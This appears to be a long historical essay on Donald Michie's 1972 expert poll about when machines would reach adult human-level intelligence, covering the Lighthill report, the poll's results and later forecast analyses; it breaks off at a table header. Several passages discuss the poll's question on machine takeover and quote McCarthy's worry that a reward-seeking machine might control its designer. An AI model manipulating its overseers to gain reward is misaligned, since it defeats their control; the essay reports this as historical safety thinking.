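# Donald Michie's 1972 poll on when machines would reach human-level intelligence

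## Donald Michie and machine intelligence research in 1972

In 1972 Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, asked British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at the adult human level. He published the answers in *Nature* in February 1973. People still cite the poll mainly because it is the earliest known expert survey on the question. When Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed such surveys in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, the next one he knew of was from 2005.

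### Michie's career up to the poll

Michie (1923–2007) came to computing through his work from 1942 to 1945 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he befriended the mathematician Alan Turing. He then went into biology. The IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie* lists an Oxford degree in human anatomy and physiology, a doctorate in mammalian genetics in 1953, and a post in surgical science at Edinburgh from 1958. His background was unusual because most of the field's pioneers were mathematicians, psychologists or engineers, according to the British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence*.

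Around 1960 Michie built a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. Computers were scarce, so he made it from about 300 matchboxes, according to the obituary notice *Michie, Donald 1923–2007*. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. Each box stood for a position in the game and held beads, with one colour for each possible move. A bead drawn at random from the box for the current position decided the machine's move. After a win Michie added beads of the colours the machine had played, and after a loss he took some away, so good moves became more likely over many games.

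According to the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh*, Michie started a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square in 1963, while still Reader in Surgical Science. By 1967 he had a personal chair and a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. He preferred "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", though both names refer to the same field. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), the *Nature* article that carried the poll, he complained that "artificial" emphasised artefacts, when the aim was a theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. He thought people make the same mistake when they associate aerodynamics with aeroplanes and forget birds.

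The department's best-known product was a robot, Freddy. The later version, Freddy II, had two-eyed vision and a mechanical arm on an overhead gantry, and could assemble wooden models from a random pile of parts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Code, Cognition and Edinburgh*. Michie's own list of what the Edinburgh programs could do in early 1973 was more modest: packing simple objects onto a confined surface, recognising a limited set of objects by sight, and solving puzzles about stacking rings on pegs.

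### What programs could do in 1972

Most of the *Nature* article describes working programs. The oldest success was Arthur Samuel's program for checkers (draughts), which learned to play as well as a good county player and far better than Samuel himself. Michie thought this had helped to discredit the cruder forms of the idea that you only get out of a computer what you put in. Programs of this kind look ahead as many moves as practicable and use a formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate the value of each position they reach. They then work backwards from these values, assuming that one player always picks the highest available and the opponent the lowest, and play the move with the best resulting value. The method worked in practice, although nobody had formally justified it.

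Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the possibilities multiply at every step. Researchers called this the "combinatorial explosion", and Michie described almost the whole craft of machine intelligence as finding ways to fight it. The main method was to use stored knowledge. His clearest figures came from DENDRAL, a program by Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg that works out the structure of organic compounds from mass spectrometer readings. For one ether, di-n-decyl, the chemical formula allows 11,428,365 molecular structures. DENDRAL's rules about chemical stability, applied to the mass spectrum, cut these to 22,366, and adding nuclear magnetic resonance data left one. On certain classes of compound, the program outperformed post-doctoral chemists.

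A puzzle by the American computer scientist John McCarthy illustrates the same point. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program that tries arrangements one after another soon has too many to check, and a bigger board makes this worse. But the colours of the squares are enough to show that it can't be done, because the two missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white. Michie accepted that noticing this was the hard part, since no program could yet invent such helpful ways of representing a problem.

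Language made the problem harder. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could hold a typed conversation about an imaginary table with blocks on it. It carried out commands to stack the blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what had happened earlier, all by using a detailed model of the table and blocks. Winograd showed that ordinary text would require much more knowledge, using a sentence in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". "They" means the councilmen, but if the ending is changed to "because they advocated revolution", it means the women. Readers work out who is meant from what they know about politics and people, and Michie concluded that understanding arbitrary texts could require anything their authors knew.

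Michie also listed seven requirements for a primitive but complete thinking system, including making plans, recovering from failures and learning general lessons from experience. The guidance software that took Apollo to the Moon and back scored significantly on only one of the seven, because its world was simple enough for equations to describe. Walking to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, which might meet locked doors and unswept stairs. By 1973 each of the seven abilities existed in at least one experimental system, but the most interesting, generalising from examples, was the least understood. Michie thought complete working models at the most primitive level were "not very far off". He treated the time it would then take to reach near-human performance as a separate question, and because he had no objective basis for an answer, he fell back on recording opinions.

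### Forecasts by individuals before 1972

Several prominent people had already predicted when machines would reach human-level intelligence, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, American founders of artificial intelligence, and I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. Muehlhauser traced their forecasts to the original sources.

| Year | Forecaster | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years. In a "visible future" machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind. |
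| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" will take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if it comes within a century. |
| 1960 | Simon | Within twenty years machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". |
| 1961 | Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." |
| 1962 | Good | Machines that can design better machines will set off an explosive development in science. Best guess: 1978. |
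| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, is more likely than not within the twentieth century. |
| 1967 | Minsky | Within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be "substantially solved". |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine will arrive around 1994, give or take ten years. |

Good's 1959 range works out to roughly 1972 to 1989, so the poll took place at the start of it. Good's best guess moved later by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970, which suggests he was following the field's progress.

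Some of these claims look bolder out of context. Simon's 1960 sentence is one of the most quoted forecasts in the field, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence.

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and many years later still called the quotation made up. Other researchers Darrach had interviewed also complained of invented quotations, and the article has obvious errors, including a reference to "Ronald Turing".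 Minsky recalled that at the time he actually shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky's denial is better supported than his account of what he believed at the time.

Some forecasts were cautious. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and he allowed that it might take much longer. But the most prominent forecasts came from a few famous men and are a poor guide to what ordinary researchers expected.

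### The Lighthill report

In the same year as the poll, Michie's field came under attack from the Science Research Council, which funded British university science and much of the field's work. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that the council had helped to set up Michie's department with a large grant, but by the early 1970s worried that AI research was not delivering what its supporters had promised. Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, was deliberately chosen from outside the field to survey it. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished the survey in July 1972. Archival notes in Agar (2020), *What is science for?*, show that he charged £491.40 for thirty-nine days' work.

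Accounts usually name the Council as the report's sponsor. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, objected that its chairman, Brian Flowers, had commissioned the report personally after seeing a draft of an official review that earmarked machine intelligence for more support. Lighthill's introduction partly supports this, since he wrote that the chairman made the decision. Agar argues from the archives that the Council also gave early direction to the supposedly independent report.

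Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, which builds machines for specific practical jobs, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system, though both had achieved less than people had hoped. He harshly criticized the third part, "building robots", which he placed between the other two and which also included chess programs and general problem solvers. Robots, he wrote, needed large amounts of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart, and their hand-eye coordination seemed to have negligible hope of approaching human levels. A general-purpose problem-solving program seemed "as remote as ever", which he blamed mainly on the combinatorial explosion. Respected scientists had written to him that they thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people were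 possible by 2000. Lighthill advised comparing such predictions with the record of earlier ones.

Lighthill and Michie agreed on a surprising amount. Both admired DENDRAL and Winograd's program, and both held that programs succeed when they contain a lot of knowledge about their subject. Lighthill took this as a setback for AI because the knowledge came from people. He argued that in a chess program, the human author supplied the intelligence and the computer supplied speed. Michie saw nothing shameful in giving a machine human knowledge, since natural intelligences also improve largely by acquiring it. Samuel's program supports Michie's view, because it beat its author. But Michie admitted that machines were still poor at generalising and could not find the right representation for themselves, so much of Lighthill's case still stands.

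Michie wrote a detailed rebuttal in August 1972 but did not publish it. When the Council printed the report in 1973, it added comments by other scientists, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces Michie's shorter reply among them. Lighthill listed McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans among the people to whom he owed ideas. Michie's first complaint, about evidence, was that Lighthill had only read their work and never asked their opinion, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's.

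His second point was that Lighthill had mistaken the equipment for the science. Engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas about flight, but the link between aircraft design and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not "building wind-tunnels". Robots were similarly test equipment for a general theory of intelligence, which Michie admitted was still primitive. He cited his *Nature* article for some of the theorems and methods already developed, so the article that carried the poll also served as part of his defence. He ended by requesting an American PDP-10 computer, which would let British groups run software from the big American laboratories.

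Michie's complaint about Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh changed over time. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but did not want anyone to run it or explain it. The two accounts are not fully consistent, but both suggest that Lighthill took only a short look.

The argument continued in June 1973 in a debate that the BBC filmed at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage* against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had earlier worked at Edinburgh. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy defended a position close to Michie's, that artificial intelligence studies the mechanisms of intellect in their own right, apart from applications and how brains work. He wrote that Lighthill had not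 recognised this even as a view to refute.

Michie dated the cancellation of the Freddy project to February 1973, the month of the *Nature* article and two months before the Lighthill report was published. Some robot work evidently continued, because the University of Edinburgh dates Freddy II to 1973–1976. According to Chilton Computing, the report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Michie recalled that trained researchers left the country when their money ran out.

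The report and quarrels inside the department both contributed to Michie's decline at Edinburgh. The quarrels had already led the university to consider moving one research group out of the department. In 1974 the university formed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer and put Michie in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, according to Williams (2024). In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill took some credit for an atmosphere in which Michie "moved to the sidelines" and claimed that AI at Edinburgh had flourished as a result. The new department had four academic staff in 1979. Michie ran his unit until 1984, when he left for the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which he had helped found.

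## The 1972 poll: questions, respondents and answers

### The origin of the questionnaire

In June 1972, a month before Lighthill finished his survey, Michie and nine other men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Michie organised the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, whose archive holds the questionnaire he used there. Powell (2023) describes the questionnaire in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Michie gave the participants two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" and when there would be "significant industrial spin-off". He also asked what would happen to human intellectual and cultural life, and about the risk of an ultimate "take-over".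 Comparing the two copies could have shown whether the discussions changed anyone's mind, but Powell does not report the answers from either day.

According to Powell, Michie later sent the same survey to the sixty-seven computer scientists whose answers he published in *Nature*. Michie's article has almost nothing on method, so AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thought it unclear in *Michie Survey* whether he had run the poll himself. Powell cites only the *Nature* article for the later mailing, so the link between the two surveys rests mainly on their questions. These match closely, down to phrases such as "significant industrial spin-off", and it is hard to think of anyone else who would have put them to researchers in the same year, so Michie almost certainly ran the poll.

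The two versions of the question differ in one phrase. The Serbelloni form refers to intelligence "approximating" that of adult humans, while the *Nature* article refers to intelligence "at adult human level", which sounds slightly harder to reach. Michie may have shortened the question to fit the caption of his graph.

### The questions and the answers

Michie plotted the answers to four questions on a graph and described the answers to two others in words.

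| Question | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a computing system shows intelligence at adult human level | 5 to 50 years, or more than 50 | 20 years or less: 27%. 20 to 50 years: 32%. More than 50 years: 42%. |
| Years until significant industrial spin-off | Number of years | On the graph only |
| Years until machine intelligence contributes to brain studies | Number of years | On the graph only |
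| Years until brain studies contribute to machine intelligence | Number of years | On the graph only |
| Effect on human intellectual and cultural life | Enhanced, unaffected or atrophy | Most chose "enhanced" |
| Risk of an ultimate takeover of human affairs by intelligent machines | Negligible, substantial or overwhelming | About half chose "negligible", most of the rest "substantial" and a few "overwhelming" |

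The questions on industry and the brain cover the two areas Lighthill considered worthwhile, automation and the study of the nervous system. Michie already knew about Lighthill's review when he planned the Serbelloni meeting, so he may have wanted evidence of what AI could contribute to both.

The percentages for human-level intelligence come from Muehlhauser, who took them from a 1973 conference paper that presented Michie's results more readably. They add up to 101 because of rounding. AI Impacts describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, which implies that very few people chose less than 20. It overstates the result when it writes that almost all participants expected to wait more than 20 years, because more than a quarter chose 20 years or less.

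Some of the 67 respondents evidently did not answer this question, because no whole number of people out of 67 rounds to 32% (21 is 31% and 22 is 33%). If each percentage was rounded from a single count, the only total between 50 and 67 that fits all three is 60. That would mean 16 people expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, 19 were in the middle group and 25 expected it to take more than 50 years. However, Muehlhauser may have added rounded figures for the shorter periods, in which case a few other totals would fit, such as 65.

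Michie gave no numbers for the questions on culture and machine takeover. He reported that most respondents expected human intellectual and cultural processes to be "enhanced" and not to atrophy if machine intelligence achieved its goals, but he did not say how many thought they would be unaffected. On takeover he counted only "those replying", so some people skipped this question too. His description implies that between a quarter and a half of those who replied thought the risk was "substantial". Unless "most" was only a bare majority on the culture question, some respondents probably expected machines to enrich human life and also saw a real risk of takeover. Michie did not publish each person's answers, so nobody can check this, or whether the people who expected human-level intelligence soonest were also the most worried.

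### The median forecast

Neither Michie nor Muehlhauser gives a median forecast, which is the middle answer when the forecasts are sorted from earliest to latest. Readers can calculate one from Muehlhauser's percentages, but the result depends on what respondents meant when they chose 50 years.

They may have meant a date about 50 years away. 27% of respondents expected human-level intelligence within 20 years and 59% expected it within 50, so the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

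Muehlhauser treats the same answer as a range from 20 to 50 years. The first 27% of respondents fall short of the halfway point by 23 percentage points, and the middle group contains 32. If the forecasts in this group lie evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median is 23/32 of the way along:

20 + 30 × (50 − 27) / 32 ≈ 42 years

That puts the median at about 2014, assuming an even spread. But people who expected to wait 30 years might have chosen 20 as the nearer answer. If everyone chose this way, the middle group would start at 35 years and the median would be about 46 years, or 2018.

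The missing answers make little difference to the median. Even if only 60 people answered, and the other seven left the question blank because they thought human-level intelligence was very distant or impossible, counting those seven with the "more than 50" group leaves 35 of 67 people, just over half, at 50 years or less. The median stays at 50 years if people meant a date, and rises from 42 to about 48 if they meant a range. On any of these readings, the typical respondent expected human-level intelligence between 2014 and 2022. A mean can't be calculated because two-fifths of the answers have no upper limit.

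### Weaknesses of the design

The most basic problem is that Michie did not define adult human level. One respondent might have pictured a machine that could hold a conversation, and another a machine that could do any job. It is also unclear whether a single experimental machine would count. Michie had reason to know this was a problem, because he had circulated a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory to win support for the Serbelloni meeting. According to Powell, Gregory argued in it that intelligence had no agreed definition and that the social consequences would vary greatly with the kind of intelligence machines had. Michie's own list of seven requirements for a primitive thinking system was much more specific than the poll's wording, although it described an earlier stage.

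Michie also does not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were, as Muehlhauser points out. Suppose someone gave human-level intelligence a 10% chance by 1992, an even chance by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2100. They could honestly have answered 20, 50 or more than 50 years, depending on whether they took the question to be about the earliest plausible date, the most likely one or a safe one. The median answer is therefore not the date by which the group thought there was an even chance of success.

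The poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, which was most of the period it covered, and this alone accounts for the eight-year gap between the two main estimates of the median. Everyone who expected a wait of more than 50 years went into a single group. That group would have included people who expected success in 60 years, people who expected it in 500 and, unless they left the question blank, people who thought it would never happen.

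Michie described the respondents only as British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". He did not name them or say how he chose them, how many came from each country or how many people he had approached. Powell shows that Michie mostly invited friends and established researchers to the Serbelloni meeting, and the poll may have gone to the same circle. Such a group could easily be too optimistic about its own field, especially when Lighthill's review was threatening its funding. But if Michie wanted respondents who would promise quick results, his selection did not work, since the most common answer was more than 50 years.

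The takeover question is the hardest to interpret. A respondent could call the risk "substantial" because a takeover was likely, or because it would be terrible even if it was unlikely, and the three answer options do not distinguish these. There was also no option between "negligible" and "substantial" for someone who thought the danger was small but worth some attention. The question asked about an "ultimate" takeover, with no time limit, so a respondent who expected human-level machines in 300 years could still have called the risk substantial. The answers are therefore weak evidence about how likely these researchers thought a takeover was, and no evidence about when they expected one. They do show that about half of those who replied did not dismiss the possibility.

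### McCarthy's letter to Michie

A single tick could leave out much of a researcher's view, as a letter from John McCarthy, then at Stanford, shows. McCarthy wrote to Michie on 21 April 1972 to set out the position he would take at the Serbelloni meeting. He thought programs could probably be made more intelligent than people in every way, but said nobody knew how long this would take. It "may be five hundred years", he wrote, "but it may be only five". He thought some fundamental discoveries were still missing, and that researchers had most likely not identified the fundamental problems. The work might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

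No answer on Michie's scale fits McCarthy's view. His range ran from five years, the shortest time on the scale, to 500, ten times the longest, so it covered every option. If he had ticked 50 as a compromise, his answer would have looked the same as that of someone who had studied the rate of progress and confidently expected success in 2022. It is not clear whether McCarthy was one of the sixty-seven respondents, but anyone who shared his uncertainty would have faced the same problem.

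The earliest source Muehlhauser found for McCarthy's well-known estimate of "five to 500 years" was a 1977 article, and he was unsure how early McCarthy had held this view. The letter dates the estimate to at least five years before that. This makes it a little more plausible that Minsky held a similar view around 1970, as he later recalled, though it is not evidence of what Minsky thought.

McCarthy's opinion on takeover would have been just as hard to record. He thought machines were unlikely to develop human-like desires for freedom or power, because someone would have to deliberately program them in. He also believed that people could devise adequate safeguards for acting on a computer's advice if they followed the approach he favoured, which was to understand intelligence first and then write programs based on what they had learned.

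McCarthy was more worried about systems that improve themselves in ways people do not understand. He wrote that a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to satisfy him. He thought such work was still too primitive to be dangerous but could become dangerous without precautions. His answer to the takeover question might therefore have been "substantial" for these systems and "negligible" for intelligent machines built another way.

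McCarthy also doubted that machines would stay at the human level for long. He thought a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with just the next generation of computer, so robots and people were unlikely to be equal partners as in science fiction. If he was right, a forecast of when machines would reach human-level intelligence was also roughly a forecast of when they would far exceed it. Michie asked for only the first forecast, and respondents who agreed with McCarthy may have imagined much more intelligent machines when they answered the takeover question than others did.

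### The Delphi study of 1973

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), the conference paper with the readable version of Michie's results, also contains a more elaborate survey. Firschein, Fischler and their colleagues worked at two Californian laboratories, Lockheed's in Palo Alto and the Stanford Research Institute. They thought machines were still remote from the complexity of human thought, and asked experts about particular products rather than human-level intelligence. Michie valued their paper enough to make it the only preliminary reading he recommended for a course he proposed at Edinburgh on the philosophy and social implications of machine intelligence.

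Firschein and three colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of the group. RAND, an American research institute, had invented it for long-term forecasting. The researchers drew up a list of 21 possible products and tested their questionnaire on colleagues and on specialists in the method, as they describe in an article for IEEE Spectrum (1974). Over three rounds, they asked 41 experts in artificial intelligence when prototypes and commercial versions would appear, and whether the likely uses and effects were possible and desirable. The article gives rounded dates for nine of the prototypes.

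| Product | What it would do | Prototype expected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognise people by voice, fingerprints or face | Late 1970s |
| Voice-response order taker | Answer spoken questions about goods and make up orders | About 1980 |
| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose illness from tests and patients' answers | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products with coordinated hand and eye | About 1980 |
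| Universal game player | Learn a new game from instruction, as a person would | By 1980 |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming data, connect facts and draw conclusions | Early 1980s |
| Robot tutor | Teach almost as well as a human teacher | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type normal speech as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Replace hearts, livers, lungs and other organs | Mid-1980s |

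Powell writes that this study closely resembled Michie's survey. Both asked experts to forecast machine intelligence, but their questions were very different. A talking typewriter can be tested fairly clearly by comparing its errors with a typist's. Nobody had one that could handle ordinary speech that well in the mid-1980s, so that forecast was too early. "Adult human level" has no such test, so two people could examine the same machine and disagree about whether it qualified.

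The two sets of forecasts are also harder to reconcile than they first appear. Almost three-quarters of the people who answered Michie's question expected human-level intelligence to take more than 20 years, while the Delphi experts expected all nine prototypes within about 15. These forecasts would be compatible if the products needed only narrow skills, but a tutor that can respond to a pupil's unexpected questions needs a great deal of general knowledge, and so does a typewriter that has to work out which words a speaker meant. Firschein and colleagues recognised this, writing that a computer could not even divide speech into words without knowing the structure of the language and often the meaning, and that perception was still far from a satisfactory solution. Like Michie, they also noted that no program could find the best way to represent a problem for itself. Their experts seem to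 have assumed that researchers would solve several of these problems within a decade.

The three rounds of the Delphi study took each expert about five hours in total, and some who disliked the method answered half-heartedly. The researchers also asked people to rate their own expertise, so that they could give more weight to those who knew most. But real experts tended to be modest and novices tended to overrate themselves, so most ratings were around "moderately expert" and did little to distinguish them. The team tried to correct for this with a calibration technique from the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, but doubted that any valid remedy existed. Michie's short form took much less effort, which may be why more people answered it.

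## How later analysts read the poll, and how its forecasts fared

### The poll in the MIRI dataset

Forty years after the poll, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined whether experts are good at forecasting human-level intelligence. It used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, the oldest from the 1950s, which two researchers had collected for the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the statements gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range, or the median answer when the source was a survey. The answers of Michie's sixty-seven respondents therefore counted as one forecast, with the same weight as a forecast by one journalist.

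The most popular forecasts put human-level intelligence 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). A common explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work look relevant but comes too late to prove the researcher wrong in mid-career. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, which counts against another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala saw good reason to expect poor forecasts, because experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level intelligence get almost no such feedback.

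The database also seems to contain the poll twice. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noticed a second survey from the same period listed under Firschein and Coles. It appears to be an accidental duplicate, because their 1973 paper reproduced Michie's results.

The method of counting matters because Michie's respondents outnumber the 62 expert forecasts in the database. Only 27% of those who answered chose 20 years or less, and some of them may have been rounding down from 30, so at most 27% expected a wait of 16 to 25 years. Michie's respondents were therefore less likely to choose this range than the experts in the database.

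Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed with the full sets of expert and non-expert forecasts. The spreads were similar, so they inferred that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because the comparison has a selection bias. Short forecasts fail first, so they are overrepresented among the failures.

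AI Impacts illustrated the problem with an imaginary group whose forecasts are always divided equally between 10, 20 and 30 years. Suppose the group makes three forecasts, one of each length, in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed: all three 10-year forecasts, two 20-year forecasts and one 30-year forecast. For the whole collection to have the same mix as the failures, people in 2010 would have to forecast very differently, for example by making six 10-year forecasts, three 20-year forecasts and no 30-year forecasts. A close match between failed forecasts and all forecasts therefore suggests that people's forecasts have changed.

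In the MIRI dataset, the typical forecast is for about twenty years ahead, and the typical gap between forecasts is also about twenty years. The bias would be small if the forecasts came in batches a century apart, because nearly all the old ones would have expired.

AI Impacts avoided the problem by directly comparing forecasts from before and after 2000, and found that they were very similar. This weakly supports Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion. People who predict the same wait in every decade may not be responding to evidence, but someone who thinks human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year should also always expect the same wait.

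### Early optimism

Grace used the poll to challenge the common belief that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. The median forecast among Michie's respondents was 50 years, while most later surveys had medians of 30 to 40 years. Grace counted only eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the MIRI dataset, far fewer than the poll's respondents, and argued that if those eleven forecasters disagreed with Michie's respondents, the eleven were the outliers. She gave the number of respondents as 63, while Michie gave 67, but the difference doesn't affect her argument.

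The other early forecasts were more optimistic. AI Impacts counted only six from before 1980, probably because it had removed duplicates, surveys and some entries that might bias the sample. All six were shorter than the dataset's overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

The two findings are compatible, because people who announce forecasts in public tend to be more optimistic than people who answer a questionnaire. The dataset is also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary researchers thought in any period.

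Grace's comparison with later surveys has two weaknesses. She pointed out that the poll seems to have had only five possible answers, so people who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If respondents meant a range, the median would be about 42 years, and most of the gap with the later surveys would disappear. The later surveys also had different respondents. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), several took place at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, where many people were working on the goal and were probably optimistic about reaching it.

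A fairer comparison is Grace's own 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the median forecast was 45 years on one wording of the question and 122 on another. Michie's respondents were about as cautious as many researchers more than forty years later, and perhaps less so. Their forecasts also don't fit what Alexander calls Platt's Law, the observation that people always forecast transformative AI about 30 years ahead.

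Powell, by contrast, regards Michie's forecasting as typical of an "AI establishment", a close network of researchers whose over-optimistic projections historians have blamed for periodic collapses in funding. Her criticism is partly about method, because she thinks Michie's group preferred numerical forecasts to the approach that anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers might have taken. The poll's results cannot settle whether she is right about that. But they don't show that the respondents as a group were over-optimistic, since more of them chose "more than 50 years" than any other answer, and only a minority expected success within 20 years.

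The poll also cannot show that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s were less overconfident than their reputation suggests. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973 and thinks most researchers had recognised the difficulty of the problem by the early to mid-1970s. Michie conducted his poll in 1972, when some respondents may already have lost their earlier confidence.

### RAND's question about a machine with a high IQ

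Coefficient Giving, the funder that published Muehlhauser's review, calls Michie's poll "by far the earliest expert survey" on human-level AI, but RAND researchers had asked a related question eight years before Michie wrote his article. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method with six expert panels on subjects ranging from population to weapons. They asked the automation panel when there would be a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. They defined understanding as the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

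Gordon and Helmer charted the panel's median without printing the year, but other parts of their report narrow it down. They listed the items in order of median date and put the IQ machine after automatic decision-making by managers, which the panel expected in 1979. Their description of the world in 2000 also includes "high-IQ machines", which their description of 1984 does not. The median was therefore almost certainly between 1984 and 2000, or 20 to 36 years ahead.

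This was sooner than the median in Michie's poll, but the questions were different. Almost no adults can score above 150, but a machine could do so without being able to learn a job or run an errand. The panel was also small. Gordon and Helmer received an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per panel in each round, and just over half of the 82 participants across the six panels were RAND staff or consultants.

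The RAND study was better designed than Michie's in one respect. Gordon and Helmer asked about probabilities and worked out the year by which each expert thought an event had an even chance of happening, whereas Michie apparently did not ask how confident people were. In the second round, they also asked the automation panel to judge the probability that computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, which is close to Michie's takeover question, but they left this out of the final list of 25 developments. Michie's poll is still the earliest known survey about human-level intelligence in general, but it was not the first to ask experts when machines would match or exceed people on a broad test of intelligence.

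### The forecasts in 1992, 2022 and 2026

The 27% of respondents who expected human-level intelligence within 20 years were wrong on any reasonable definition. The commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems, programs with specialised knowledge of one subject. Muehlhauser gives the example of R1, which was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986 but could only help configure computer orders.

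The 32% who chose 50 years came much closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Alexander's judges credited it with five of the milestones in Grace's surveys. Researchers surveyed a few months earlier had expected these five to take between four and ten years. Michie's respondents had picked, 50 years ahead, a year of rapid progress that these later experts missed. This was probably luck, since 50 was a round number and the only option between 20 and "more than 50". Few researchers thought AI had reached the human level in general by 2022, so the forecast failed if the respondents meant a firm deadline.

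Whether machines had reached "adult human level" by December 2026 depends heavily on what the phrase means. Michie did not require the machine to have a body, do a job or cost less than a person. If he meant intellectual ability on difficult problems, there is a strong case that current systems qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a May 2026 estimate by the research group METR that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take human experts about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Very few adults could do such work.

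The case is weaker if an adult's intelligence includes everything an ordinary adult does. Michie's example of a difficult task was a walk to the tobacconist, and robots have improved more slowly than software. The choice of definition also affects forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours considers their definition too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, and too lenient because it does not require a system to work independently for long periods or make original scientific discoveries. As recently as 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI 50 years away, the same distance as in Michie's poll.

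If AI reached the human level in 2026, it took 54 years, so the people who chose "more than 50 years" were correct, though 50 was the closest number on the form. If it arrives in 2033, the wait will have been 61 years and the "more than 50" group will be more clearly right. Their answer was the safest available but also the least informative, because it would be wrong only if AI had reached the human level by 2022.

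### Comparison with recent surveys

The largest recent survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and published the final paper in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer survey in April and May 2026, as part of a regular panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public.

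| Survey | What machines must do | Median or even-chance date | Years ahead |
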